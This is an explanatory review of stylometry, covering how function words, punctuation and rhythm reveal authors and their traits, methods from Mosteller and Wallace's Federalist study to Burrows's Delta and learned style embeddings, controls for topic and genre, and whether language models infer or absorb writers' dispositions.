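# Author traits revealed by writing style, and whether language models absorb them

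## What it means for a trait to show in writing style

Writing style is the way a text puts its subject into words, as distinct from the subject itself. Two people can give the same opinion of ice cream in different styles. One writes, "I'd have to say that I like ice cream." The other writes, "The experience of eating a scoop of ice cream is certainly quite satisfactory." These invented examples come from *The Psychological Functions of Function Words* (Chung and Pennebaker, 2007), which describes the first writer as a bit tentative and the second as formal and stiff. Many readers would agree, and some would also guess each writer's age, schooling or temperament, although the opinion itself is no evidence of any of these.

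Some of the difference is easy to count. The first sentence has "I" twice in nine words and no article ("a" or "the"). The second has two articles in thirteen words and no "I". Stylometry is the statistical measurement of such differences. Researchers have used it for decades to work out who wrote a text, and more recently to estimate what kind of person wrote it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have had ample opportunity to learn the same patterns. It is less clear whether they do, and whether learning from a style also makes a model behave more like the people who write that way.

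### Form and meaning

A non-semantic feature is a property of a text that can vary while the text's subject and claims stay the same. Examples include sentence length and several features of punctuation. The best-studied are the rates of function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "I" and "but" that reveal little about the topic. English has fewer than 400 function words, but according to Chung and Pennebaker they make up over half of the words in daily speech, so even a single page contains many of them.

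*Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics* (Juola, 2020) gives a clear example of wording that can vary without changing the meaning. In a standard table setting, the fork lies "to the left", "on the left" or "at the left" of the plate, and guides to table manners use all three phrases for the same position. Readers may not notice which preposition they saw, but a computer can count them.

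Other function words also carry content. "I" is as grammatical as "of", but it also refers to someone, and Chung and Pennebaker take it as a sign that the speaker is briefly attending to the self. In the spring of 2000 Rudolph Giuliani, then mayor of New York, announced the end of his marriage, learned that he had prostate cancer and dropped out of a Senate race. First-person singular pronouns rose from about 2% of his words at press conferences to over 7%. The increase may reflect greater attention to himself, but it may also reflect his subject, since it is hard to discuss your own separation and diagnosis without saying "I". Because his style and content changed together, the pronoun count cannot separate the two.

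Articles also carry some meaning. In "he gave her the ring", "the" implies that the listener knows which ring. How often articles appear depends partly on the kind of writing. Chung and Pennebaker found that articles made up 6.6% of the words in their own chapter, compared with 4.0% in normal speech, a gap that surely owes more to academic prose than to either author's character.

Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, warns against overrating how independent function words are of content. Personal pronouns shift with genre and narrative perspective, and many researchers delete them before comparing authors. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, goes further, rejecting the idea that style is a filter laid over finished content and arguing that it comes from a person or group interacting with a particular situation. If Nini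 is right, probably no feature is completely non-semantic. The term "non-semantic" is still useful as a matter of degree if researchers check each feature in each kind of text instead of trusting a list.

### Which author, or what kind of author

Authorship attribution means deciding which individual wrote a text. Author profiling means inferring what kind of person wrote it, such as their age, first language or personality. Juola (2008), in *Authorship Attribution*, treats the two as versions of one problem, and they use much the same methods. But a feature can be good for one and useless for the other. Juola knows of no explanation by age, gender or region for the choice between "to the left" and "at the left", so that habit could help to identify a writer while revealing nothing about the writer's background. Conversely, in a kidnapping case Juola describes, the ransom note asked for the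 money to be left on the "devil strip", a name used only around Akron, Ohio, for the grass between street and sidewalk. The phrase linked the writer to Akron but didn't identify the individual.

Modern stylometry began with identifying the authors of disputed texts. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) studied the *Federalist* papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. It was disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. The two men wrote very similarly, and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. How often they used certain small words was more useful for telling them apart. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison used it about once per six thousand.

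Mosteller and Wallace excluded words like "war", whose rate jumps with the topic, and narrowed 165 candidates to 30. For each word they compared how probable the observed count would be under each man's habits, then added the results:

$$\text{log odds}=\sum_{w}\log\frac{P(\text{count of }w\mid\text{Hamilton})}{P(\text{count of }w\mid\text{Madison})}$$

A positive total favours Hamilton and a negative one Madison. The probabilities depend on an assumption about how steady a writer's habits are. The simplest model (the Poisson distribution) gives each author a fixed rate for each word. Mosteller and Wallace also tried a model that lets the rate vary from essay to essay (the negative binomial), which fitted some words better and produced much less extreme odds. This second model assigned all 98 papers of known authorship to the right author, but the test was fairly easy because the rates had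 been estimated from the same papers.

The statisticians attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, but the odds were still 80 to 1 after corrections. They were surprised that ordinary words such as "to", "of" and "by" contributed more to the result than "upon". They also doubted their largest odds, because Madison might have heavily revised drafts by Hamilton, or someone might have made an arithmetic error. Given such possibilities, they thought even odds of thousands to one were perhaps a bit extreme.

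Profiling applies the same procedure to two groups instead of two men. Researchers collect texts by, say, men and women, find the counts that differ, and use them to classify new texts. This is harder than the *Federalist* case because a group contains thousands of people with different habits, who often differ from one another by more than the groups differ on average. Hamilton and Madison had also written on the same subject, for the same newspapers, in the same months, which groups such as teenagers and pensioners seldom do.

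Psychologists came to study function words through research on writing and health. In the 1980s James Pennebaker and colleagues found that people who wrote about traumatic experiences for 15 to 30 minutes a day, over three or four days, later had better physical health. To see which kinds of words went with the improvement, they built Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what percentage of a text falls into each of several dozen word categories. By the time Pennebaker, Mehl and Niederhoffer published their review *Psychological Aspects of Natural Language Use* (2003), psychologists were interested in function words in their own right. Pronouns interested them most, even though Mosteller and Wallace had singled out pronouns, along with auxiliary verbs, as "dangerously contextual".

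### Why a trait might leave a mark

Nini draws on cognitive linguistics to explain why people use function words such as "the" at different rates. People speak and write largely in chunks, ready-made stretches such as "I don't know if" that repetition has fixed in procedural memory, which also stores skills like driving. One estimate that Nini cites attributes about 55% of the choices in a text to prefabricated material. Each person has heard and repeated different language, so each has a slightly different stock of chunks. Chunks contain function words, so people end up using those words at different rates without having any preference for the words themselves.

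Some evidence supports this. If function-word counts are only a rough stand-in for the chunks, then recording which short sequences an author uses, regardless of how often, should identify authors about as well. A conference talk, *Why do function word frequencies vary across individuals?* (2023), reports preliminary results in which it did. In *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) built a method that measures how much more probable a text is under one candidate's grammar than under the grammar of a reference population. It performed better than seven existing methods in tests on twelve datasets. This support is indirect, because a method can succeed for reasons other than the theory behind it.

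If style is habit, writers may have little conscious control over it. Stylometrists often say so, but the evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. Kestemont notes that the relevant experiments tested readers. When asked to count the letter "f" in a short sentence, most people miss some of those in "of", which shows how people read function words but not whether they control them when writing. Writers can change their style when they try. Brennan and Greenstadt's *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* reports that people with no background in stylometry spent 30 to 40 minutes disguising their style, and the attribution methods then did no better than random guessing. The claim of limited control is therefore safest for people who have no reason to disguise their style.

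Private habit explains why individuals differ in style. A group can have its own style only if its members share something, and one candidate is convention. Nini compares convention to a path across a field, which forms without a plan because people keep walking the same way. People who talk mostly to one another come to share conventions. Schools teach some conventions deliberately, so a writer who spells "colour" with a "u" probably did not learn to spell in the United States. Daelemans, in *Explanation in Computational Stylometry*, counts education and the region where someone acquired the language among the sources of style, alongside age, gender, personality and mental health. These sources overlap in real populations, so if the worriers in a sample also had more schooling, an apparent sign of worry could be a sign of schooling.

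Traits can also show in style through psychological factors such as attention and emotion. A person absorbed in private troubles has more reason to write "I", and one thinking about friends and family has more reason to write "we" or "they". Mental capacity may matter too. By one estimate, people can hold only about four chunks in mind at once, so a tired or ill writer might avoid long sentences with several nested clauses. Brain injuries can affect language much more drastically. Damage to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, often leaves slow speech with hardly any function words, while damage to Wernicke's area, in the temporal lobe, can leave fluent speech made up mostly of function words and empty of content. Injuries this severe are poor evidence about small differences between healthy writers.

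In all these accounts, the person shapes the style. Chung and Pennebaker also tested whether changing people's style would change their psychology. In several studies they induced people to use "we" or "I", or to change their pronouns when writing about emotional upheavals, and found no effect on any of their psychological measures. They concluded that function words most likely reflect mental activity rather than shape it. These null results cannot rule out a small effect, but nothing in their work suggests a large one.

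### Traits and states

A trait is a lasting characteristic of a person, such as a first language or a tendency to worry. A state is a passing condition, such as a low mood. Either can affect how often a person uses a given word. In a study that Chung and Pennebaker describe, researchers followed over 1,000 bloggers through the two months before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. First-person singular pronouns fell from 7.1% of words to 5.9% within hours, then rose to 6.7% after about a week and stayed there. The initial drop presumably reflected a change in the bloggers' states rather than their personalities.

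Style also varies with the person being addressed. On the White House tapes, Richard Nixon's rate of first-person singular pronouns was 3.0% with John Ehrlichman, 3.9% with John Dean and 5.1% with H. R. Haldeman. Chung and Pennebaker connect the differences to status and distance, saying that Nixon treated Haldeman as something close to a partner and was more distant with the other two. A single text from each person cannot separate the effects of trait, mood and audience, so a researcher who wants to measure a trait needs several texts from different occasions, preferably addressed to different people. Even then, as Daelemans points out, nobody has studied on a large scale how much an individual's style changes with age.

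### From human readers to language models

Nini and colleagues use "language model" in the broad sense of any statistical model that assigns probabilities to stretches of language. Their model describes one author's grammar at a time, whereas the models behind today's chatbots learn from millions of authors together, mostly without labels showing who wrote what.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to make the token that came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, for instance to turn it into a helpful assistant. While a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which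 researchers can search for signs of a property of the writer. A persona is a coherent character that a model can write as, with its own style, opinions and habits. The polite assistant is one of many personas a model can write as.

During pretraining, a model can predict text better if it estimates who is writing. After "colour" and "lorry", "chemist's shop" becomes more likely than "drugstore" because the writer is probably British. If worried people choose slightly different words, a model that detects worry in the first paragraph will predict the second a little better. Estimating from a text who wrote it, or what kind of person did, is called author inference. Although this skill would help with prediction, only experiments can show which traits a model has learned to infer.

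Disposition transfer is a change in a model's own default behaviour towards the dispositions of the people whose writing it was trained on. A model could recognise a disposition without acquiring it, just as a detective can tell from a note that its writer was panicking without starting to panic. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on cooking instructions by anxious people, none of whom mentions being anxious. The model might become better at recognising anxious writers or pick up their punctuation, but neither change would be disposition transfer. It would be disposition transfer if the model started to give more fearful advice about money to a stranger who writes in a neutral style.

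A researcher tests author inference by keeping the model fixed and varying the text it reads, and tests disposition transfer by training models on different texts and asking each one the same neutral questions. Imitation can be mistaken for disposition transfer, because a model that continues an anxious person's diary will sound anxious while the diary is in its context, however it behaves elsewhere.

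Chung and Pennebaker tried to change people by changing the pronouns they used, and failed. Their result is little guide to whether language models absorb traits from text, because the volunteers' psychology had already been formed by the rest of their lives, whereas a model starts pretraining with no dispositions and learns only from text.

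## Measuring function words, punctuation and rhythm

To compare two styles, a researcher splits each text into units, chooses features and counts them, divides the counts by the text's length, puts the resulting rates on a common scale, and compares them with the rates in other texts. Each step involves choices, some of which change the result.

Programs differ in how they tokenise a text, or split it into words and punctuation marks. A program may treat "couldn't" as one word, as "could" and "n't", or as "couldn" and "t". Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, list "couldn" among the thousand most frequent words of 75 English novels, so their program evidently split words at the apostrophe.

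Cleaning a text can also remove evidence of style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) put classic novels in lower case and deleted all characters outside the basic ASCII set, such as curly quotation marks and long dashes, before training models on them. This does little harm to a study of function words but would spoil one of punctuation. Keeping every character is also risky, because a model may pick up differences that come from a writer's software. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) trained a model on Reddit posts that was sensitive to whether writers used straight or curly apostrophes, which may depend on their phone or word processor.

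Dividing a word's count by the length of the text makes texts comparable, so 12 uses of "of" in 400 words and 30 in 1,000 are both 3%. But the rate of a common word like "the" varies between texts by whole percentage points, while that of a rare word varies by hundredths of a point, so common words would dominate the comparison. Researchers therefore usually convert each rate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average in a reference corpus, which is a collection of comparable texts. When Evert and colleagues left this step out, words below the hundred most frequent had hardly any effect on their results.

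To compare texts, researchers can compute a distance between them or train a classifier. A classifier learns from labelled examples which weighted combination of features best separates authors, or groups such as older and younger writers.

### What to count

| Feature family | What researchers count | How topic and circumstances get in |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | The rate of each grammatical word | Pronouns depend on whom the text is about |
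| Punctuation | The rate of each mark, and the sequence of marks once the words are gone | Dialogue brings quotation marks; editors and software alter marks |
| Sentence length | The average, spread and order of lengths | Dialogue is often choppy, legal prose long-winded |
| Syllables and stress | Syllables per word; patterns of strong and weak syllables | Technical subjects need long words |
| Parts of speech | Sequences such as article, adjective, noun | Recipes are full of commands |
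| Character n-grams | Every run of n characters, such as "ing" or a comma followed by a space | Names and topic words get in piece by piece |
| Spelling and errors | Variants such as "colour", typing errors, missing apostrophes | Little topic, but haste, spellcheckers and editors matter |
| Word categories | The percentage of words on each of a dictionary's lists | Lists for family or death largely record the subject |

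Prepositions vary with the kind of writing, as pronouns and articles do. A passage quoted in *Success Rates in Most-frequent-word-based Authorship Attribution* links heavy use of prepositions to descriptive or reflective writing, and light use to action on "a barer stage". Many studies use the most frequent words in the corpus instead of hand-picked function words, but longer lists include more words that reflect topic. In the novels that Evert and colleagues studied, the words ranked 901 to 905 were "gold", "Robert", "sky", "couldn" and "honest". To limit this, *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) takes two common steps, removing pronouns and dropping words that occur in too few of the texts.

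Averages have a poor record as measures of rhythm. Juola lists average sentence length, average word length and average syllables per word among the measures that scholars proposed and then largely discarded. Hamilton and Madison, for example, have nearly identical average sentence lengths, so that measure does little to distinguish them. An average also discards most of the information. Four sentences of 5, 35, 5 and 35 words have the same average as four of 20 words. Reordering them as 5, 5, 35 and 35 changes neither the average nor the spread. Correlating each sentence's length with the next one's does capture the order, giving −1 for the alternating text and +0.5 for the other.

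Cusum, a method based on order, became notorious. It takes a sequence of measurements, traditionally something like the percentage of two- and three-letter words, subtracts the average from each and plots the running total. For the values 8, 6, 7, 5, 3, 0, 9, 2, whose average is 5, the running total is 3, 4, 6, 6, 4, −1, 3, 0. The plot is supposed to show whether a text is uniform. English courts heard cusum evidence in several criminal cases in the early 1990s, although researchers soon disputed its accuracy. Then, on live television, its advocate Morton failed to distinguish a convicted felon's writing from that of the Chief Justice of England. Juola notes that some evidence supports later variants.

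Researchers can also study the order of punctuation marks by removing the words and counting how often one mark follows another. "Well, I tried; it broke, again." becomes comma, semicolon, comma, full stop. To measure rhythm, they can use a pronouncing dictionary to label each syllable by its stress, so that "the door of the shed" becomes weak, strong, weak, weak, strong. However, the dictionary is based on one accent and leaves out many names.

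Grammar alone carries some information about authors. *Authorship attribution for small texts* (2007) describes how Stamatatos and colleagues used a program to divide sentences into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on. Using only this structure, they picked the right author out of ten for 81% of texts, and adding word-based features raised this to 87%. Programs that analyze grammar make mistakes, which affect the measurements. In an example sentence about Mr. Heathcliff, "such" is put in the verb phrase with "are", although it belongs with "a suitable pair".

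LIWC, Pennebaker's word-counting program, looks up each word of a text in its category lists. "I was so happy when my sister called" has eight words. "I" and "my" give 25% first-person singular pronouns, "happy" gives 12.5% positive emotion, and "sister" gives 12.5% family. Changing "so" to "not" reverses the meaning but leaves all three figures unchanged. Errors like this may partly average out over long texts. But the categories also mix style with subject matter at any text length, so only the grammatical ones, such as pronouns, come close to being independent of meaning.

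### Burrows's Delta

The most widely used distance in literary stylometry is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, define it as the mean absolute difference between two texts' z-scores:

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|,\qquad z_i(A)=\frac{f_i(A)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

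Here $f_i(A)$ is the rate of word $i$ in text $A$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that word's rate in the reference corpus, and $n$ is the number of words on the list.

Suppose Ann and Ben each write a note about the same shed. Ann's 25-word note reads, "The door of the shed was open, and I saw that the rain had ruined the top of the box I kept my letters in." Ben's 20-word note reads, "I found the shed open, but I think my letters are mostly fine, although I lost one box to rain." Ann uses "the" five times, "of" twice and "I" twice. Ben uses "the" once, "of" never and "I" three times. The calculation below uses invented reference values for notes of this length.

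| Word | Ann's rate | Ben's rate | Corpus mean | Standard deviation | Ann's z | Ben's z | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 20% | 5% | 6% | 5 | 2.80 | −0.20 | 3.00 |
| of | 8% | 0% | 3% | 4 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 2.00 |
| I | 8% | 15% | 4% | 5 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

Delta is (3.00 + 2.00 + 1.40) / 3, or about 2.13. This figure means little without another to compare it with. If a 25-word note by Carol has "the" four times, "of" once and "I" twice, its Delta from Ann's note is only 0.60, so by this measure Carol's style is closer to Ann's than the other writer's is.

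Pronin and Kazartsev point out that the corpus mean cancels out because it is subtracted from both texts' rates. For "the", the difference is 15 percentage points divided by 5. The corpus still supplies the standard deviation, so a difference between two texts counts for more when most writers use the word at a similar rate. Readers can also see how much each word adds to the total and check whether a result comes from grammatical words or from a character's name.

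Researchers often use between 50 and 500 words and choose the candidate author with the lowest Delta. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) proposes converting the Delta values into probabilities, with each candidate's probability proportional to $e^{-c\Delta}$, where $c$ is a constant. The probabilities add up to one even if the real author is not on the list.

Cosine Delta, a popular variant, measures the angle between the two lists of z-scores and ignores the overall size of the deviations. Evert and colleagues tested both versions on three novels by each of 25 authors, in English, French and German. Cosine Delta grouped the novels by author more accurately, whatever the length of the word list. Their follow-up, *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (2017), concluded that authorship shows more in the pattern of deviations across many words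 than in the size of those deviations or in a few special words. Pronin and Kazartsev caution that no variant performs best on every corpus.

### Learning style from pairs of texts

Delta needs a list of features, whereas a learned style representation gets its features from training. A neural network converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a position in an abstract space. Training adjusts the network so that texts by the same author are close together and texts by different authors are far apart. This training requires only usernames as labels, so researchers can use enormous amounts of social media text.

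The best-known example is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which Rivera-Soto and colleagues introduced in 2021. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) uses a version trained on Reddit comments by a million authors. According to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), the hope is that training on diverse authors will favour what stays constant in a person's writing, chiefly style, over changing topics. The same study acknowledges that it may be impossible to separate style and topic completely.

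LUAR also works on other kinds of text. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested it on blogs using AUC, the probability that a method scores two texts by the same author as more similar than two texts by different authors (0.5 is chance). LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 with five posts combined. A simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.54.

Usernames are an imperfect label for style because people keep returning to their favourite subjects. A network that learns that someone writes about open relationships will often match their texts correctly. Wegmann and colleagues changed the training examples so that each different-author text came from the same Reddit conversation, where topic is less help. A network trained without this control had an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author texts came from anywhere, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. The network trained with the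 control scored 0.71 and 0.69, respectively.

Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, generated their training examples. For each of 40 style features, such as contractions, articles or the active voice, they had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences that say nearly the same thing, with one sentence using the feature more than the other. Training moves an active sentence about a handbag closer to an active sentence about tropical diseases and further from a passive sentence about the handbag. The final version mixes these examples with those of Wegmann and colleagues. The 40 features include frequent punctuation but neither stress nor the order of sentence lengths, so the synthetic half of the training helps little with rhythm.

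A demanding test checks whether a model scores a sentence as more similar to one in the same style or to one with the same content. The same-style sentence scored higher only 3% of the time with LUAR, 22% with the embeddings of Wegmann and colleagues, and 29% with StyleDistance. Guessing would give 50%, so all three reflect content more than style when the two conflict, although they are meant to be content-independent. StyleDistance did well on formality (72%) but poorly on contractions (20%) and on replacing letters with numbers (12%).

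### One language model per author

Stropkay and colleagues measured style with language models directly. They took eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on 643,041 tokens by a single author. They then measured how well each model predicted a book by that author that it had not seen, and books by the other seven. The measure is cross-entropy loss, the average surprise per token:

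$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_t\mid\text{preceding tokens})$$

A lower loss means better prediction. Each model trained until its loss on its own author fell to 3.0, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so that no model had an advantage from longer training. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different held-out books and samples. Every time, the model trained on a book's author had the lowest loss on that book. The method also assigned the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson instead of L. Frank Baum, as earlier stylometry had.

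A novelist's books share subjects as well as style, so a model trained on *Oz* books can predict another *Oz* book partly from its subject matter. Stropkay and colleagues therefore retrained the models on altered texts. The models reliably recognised their author in six of eight cases when a marker replaced every function word, in five when a marker replaced every content word, and in three when only part-of-speech labels remained. Function words and their arrangement were thus enough to identify most of the novelists, though they gave a weaker signal than the full text. The models learned these patterns only by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, although a model trained on many writers at once faces a different task.

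### Current performance

Identifying an author is easier among eight novelists than among thousands of candidates. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 authors from Reddit, mailing lists, Wikipedia and books, with 50 texts of at least 100 words to learn each author's style. It measured how often a system ranked the true author of a new text among its top eight candidates, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 attempts. A set of 96 grammatical and lexical features reached 15% at best. StyleDistance reached 34%, LUAR 57%, and SADIRI, an embedding designed to work across genres, 78%.

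StyleDistance is thus well behind LUAR at finding authors, although it was the best of the three at ignoring content in the earlier test. LUAR may be benefiting from topic, or 40 features may be too few to tell 40,000 people apart. Topic is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because when Yadav and colleagues tested SADIRI on posts from Reddit communities missing from each author's training texts, its score fell only from 75% to 68%.

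The study also suggests that many writers have more than one style. In 79% of the fitted author models, two or more clusters of style described the writer better than one. Authors also became harder to recognise within two years of their last training text, and their writing seemed to have shifted to a new style of similar complexity. This is large-scale evidence of the drift that Daelemans found missing from the literature, though it covers years rather than a lifetime.

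*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models, without extra training, on texts in ten languages. When searching 21,808 candidates for another text by the same author, the best model ranked one in its top five only 25.8% of the time. Results were much better for deciding whether two given texts share an author, with an error rate of 7.6% on both same-author and different-author pairs. The two results are compatible, since wrongly accepting 7.6% of 21,808 candidates would produce over 1,600 false matches. The error rate may also be misleadingly low, because a pool of ten languages contains many pairs that are easy to tell apart.

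The best success rate differed widely by genre, at 83.8% for research papers and 8.8% for media reviews, perhaps partly because scientists keep writing about the same topic. Simple character n-grams reached 19.7% overall, not far below the best method. The best performers had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger and newer models might do better.

### How much text is enough

Text length limits all these methods. Suppose a writer's long-run rate of "of" is 3%. If each word is an independent draw, the standard error of the measured rate in a text of $N$ words is

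$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With $p=0.03$ and $N=200$, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. The expected count is six, but counts from about one to eleven would be unremarkable, giving measured rates of roughly 0.6% to 5.4%. In 5,000 words, the standard error falls to 0.24 points and the range narrows to about 2.5% to 3.5%. Using this word alone, a writer with a true rate of 3.5% would be impossible to distinguish from one with a rate of 3% in 200 words, and still hard to distinguish in 5,000. Rare words are even less reliable in short samples. Hamilton's "upon", at three per thousand words, would be missing from more than half of all 200-word samples. Mosteller and Wallace also found that real texts are less regular than independent draws, so the true errors are usually larger.

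Combining many words helps, but only up to a point. Eder had earlier recommended at least 5,000 words for reliable attribution, and later, in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, tried to attribute random samples of increasing size from each of 100 English novels. For many novels, such as Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. Others needed far more, and samples from Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* were never attributed to Stevenson, however long they were. Nobody knows in advance how long a sample an anonymous text needs, or whether any length will work, so Eder suggests checking whether repeated samples keep pointing to the same author. If they don't, the attribution may be unreliable.

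Learned representations need less text. On AuthBench, the language model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 13.5% of texts of up to ten tokens, 20.2% of those up to 100, 43.9% of those up to 500 and 54.3% of longer ones. But such systems were already trained on vast amounts of other people's writing. Stropkay and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and these needed several novels per author.

For research on traits, short texts have a further cost: they make real relations look weaker. Suppose people's true rates of "of" have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and correlate with age at $r=0.20$. The correlation a study should expect to observe is

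$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+SE^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the true spread between people. With 200 words per person this gives 0.08, and with 5,000 words 0.18. Recruiting thousands more people would establish the 0.08 more precisely, but it would not make any one person's 200 words a better guide to their age.

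## Separating style from topic and judging an accuracy claim

Short texts make a real link between style and a trait look weaker than it is. Topic can make the link look stronger, because a classifier can be very accurate even when style contributes little. Suppose a classifier is trained on posts by teenagers and by people in their thirties. Teenagers write about school, so the classifier learns that "homework" indicates a young writer. It may then guess most ages correctly without using style at all, but it may also label a 35-year-old teacher as a teenager for complaining about marking homework.

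This is topic leakage, in which a classifier seems to detect style but is in fact relying on what the text is about. Juola points out that any two retellings of Little Red Riding Hood will probably contain "basket" and "wolf", whoever wrote them. Often the problem can be seen only in the classifier's errors. In *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) sorted a gender classifier's errors by topic. Women had written more of the posts about shoes and handbags, and the classifier tended to mistake men who wrote about these topics for women.

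### Controls and what each one misses

The simplest control is to count only function words. This removes "homework", but pronouns still vary with the subject.

A second control, masking, hides content words and names but keeps the rest of the text in order. Stamatatos's text distortion keeps the most frequent words of a corpus and replaces the others with placeholder symbols. "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" becomes something like "The xxxx and xxxx are xxxxxxx in the xxxxxx". *POSNoise* (2020) describes a later version that replaces topic words with their parts of speech and keeps a fixed list of stylistic words and phrases. Masking by frequency can miss common topic words. In a corpus of teenagers' posts, for example, "school" may be frequent enough to stay visible. Masking also leaves the genre visible, because a recipe with its ingredients hidden still has the grammar of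 a recipe.

In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) hide the frequent words instead of the topic words, and train a model only on the words left, such as "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden". If this model does well, a classifier could pass the same test by using topic, although this doesn't prove that any particular classifier does so.

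Researchers can also give everyone the same writing task. The *Federalist* papers came close to this by accident. But people given the same task can still write about different things. If the task is to describe last weekend, the teenagers will write about homework. A narrower task reduces these differences, but its results may not apply to other kinds of writing.

Another common control is to train on some topics and test on others. Sawatphol and colleagues show that this can fail when topics with different labels, such as "restaurants" and "cooking", share much of their vocabulary. They found a similar problem in a popular collection of fan fiction, where supposedly separate topics shared names and keywords. To address this, they measure how similar the topics are and keep only a dissimilar set.

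In *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021), Altakrori and colleagues propose a stricter test that reverses the link between author and topic. Suppose that Ann writes about sport and Ben about politics in the training texts, and they swap topics in the test texts. A classifier that relies on style can still tell them apart, but one that relies on topic will usually pick the wrong author. A similar test for age would need texts by teenagers about pensions and by retirees about homework, and such texts are rare.

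Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps nearly the same meaning, so a classifier that stays accurate on paraphrased text was probably relying on meaning. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, had a small language model rewrite texts "for clarity and professionalism", then tested whether LUAR, the style embedding trained on Reddit, could identify the authors. On personal blogs by 50 writers, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15%. On news articles by 25 Reuters journalists, it barely changed, from 71% to 70%. Each journalist covered a fixed subject, so LUAR could succeed by recognising the subject. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the rewriting model adds its own style and a classifier trained on unedited text may fail only because the rewritten text is unfamiliar.

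Malik and Awan also shuffled the words of each text. LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%. The accuracy of MiniLM, an embedding built to capture meaning, fell only from 38.5% to 36%. This quick check detects sensitivity to word order but not to style in general, because a method that counts function words would give the same answer after shuffling.

Even when topic is controlled, a classifier can succeed by recognising individuals. If some of Priya's posts are in the training set and others are in the test set, it can learn that her habitual sign-off belongs to a 34-year-old and get her age right without having learned anything about people in their thirties. All of a writer's texts should therefore be in either the training set or the test set. Names and signatures can make individuals very easy to recognise. When Malik and Awan removed sign-off names and quoted text from a collection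 of company emails, LUAR's accuracy at identifying authors fell from 71% to 58%. Splitting by author does not control for topic, however, because the classifier can still use mentions of homework to identify teenagers whose writing it has never seen.

### Genre as a hidden cause

A genre is a kind of text with its own purpose and conventions, such as a diary or a news report. Genres differ in function words as well as topic, so a profiler that uses only function words can still mistake a difference in genre for a difference in an author trait.

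In the early 2000s, Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni searched 256 features of British texts for signs of the author's gender and kept the 16 most useful. Women used more pronouns, while men used more determiners such as "the". The method identified the author's gender with about 80% accuracy when the researchers modelled fiction and non-fiction separately, but accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored the distinction. A website called the Gender Genie turned the method into a popular game.

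*Gender and genre variation in weblogs* (Herring and Paolillo, 2006) tested whether these differences remain when women and men write the same kind of text. The study used 127 entries from 44 blogs, split about equally between diary entries, about the blogger's own life, and filter entries, which comment on outside events. Diary entries contained more of the supposedly female features, whoever wrote them. Filter entries contained more of the supposedly male ones, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The author's gender had no significant overall effect on either set of features. For example, one man's diary entry used "I" and its variants 14 times in 194 words, while a woman's filter entry about the Iraq war used "the" 11 times in 158 words.

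Among bloggers in general, women wrote more of the diary blogs and men wrote almost all of the filter blogs. A classifier trained on a random sample of blogs would therefore use "I" to guess gender, although the word mainly indicated a diary. The choice of genre may reveal something about a writer, but it isn't a difference in style.

The study was too small to rule out modest gender differences, and a few features did differ. Women used "we" more, and men used more numbers. Herring and Paolillo also ran 66 of their entries through the Gender Genie, which got the author's gender right 45.5% of the time. Its guesses matched the genre 61% of the time, but with so few entries, neither figure is clearly different from chance.

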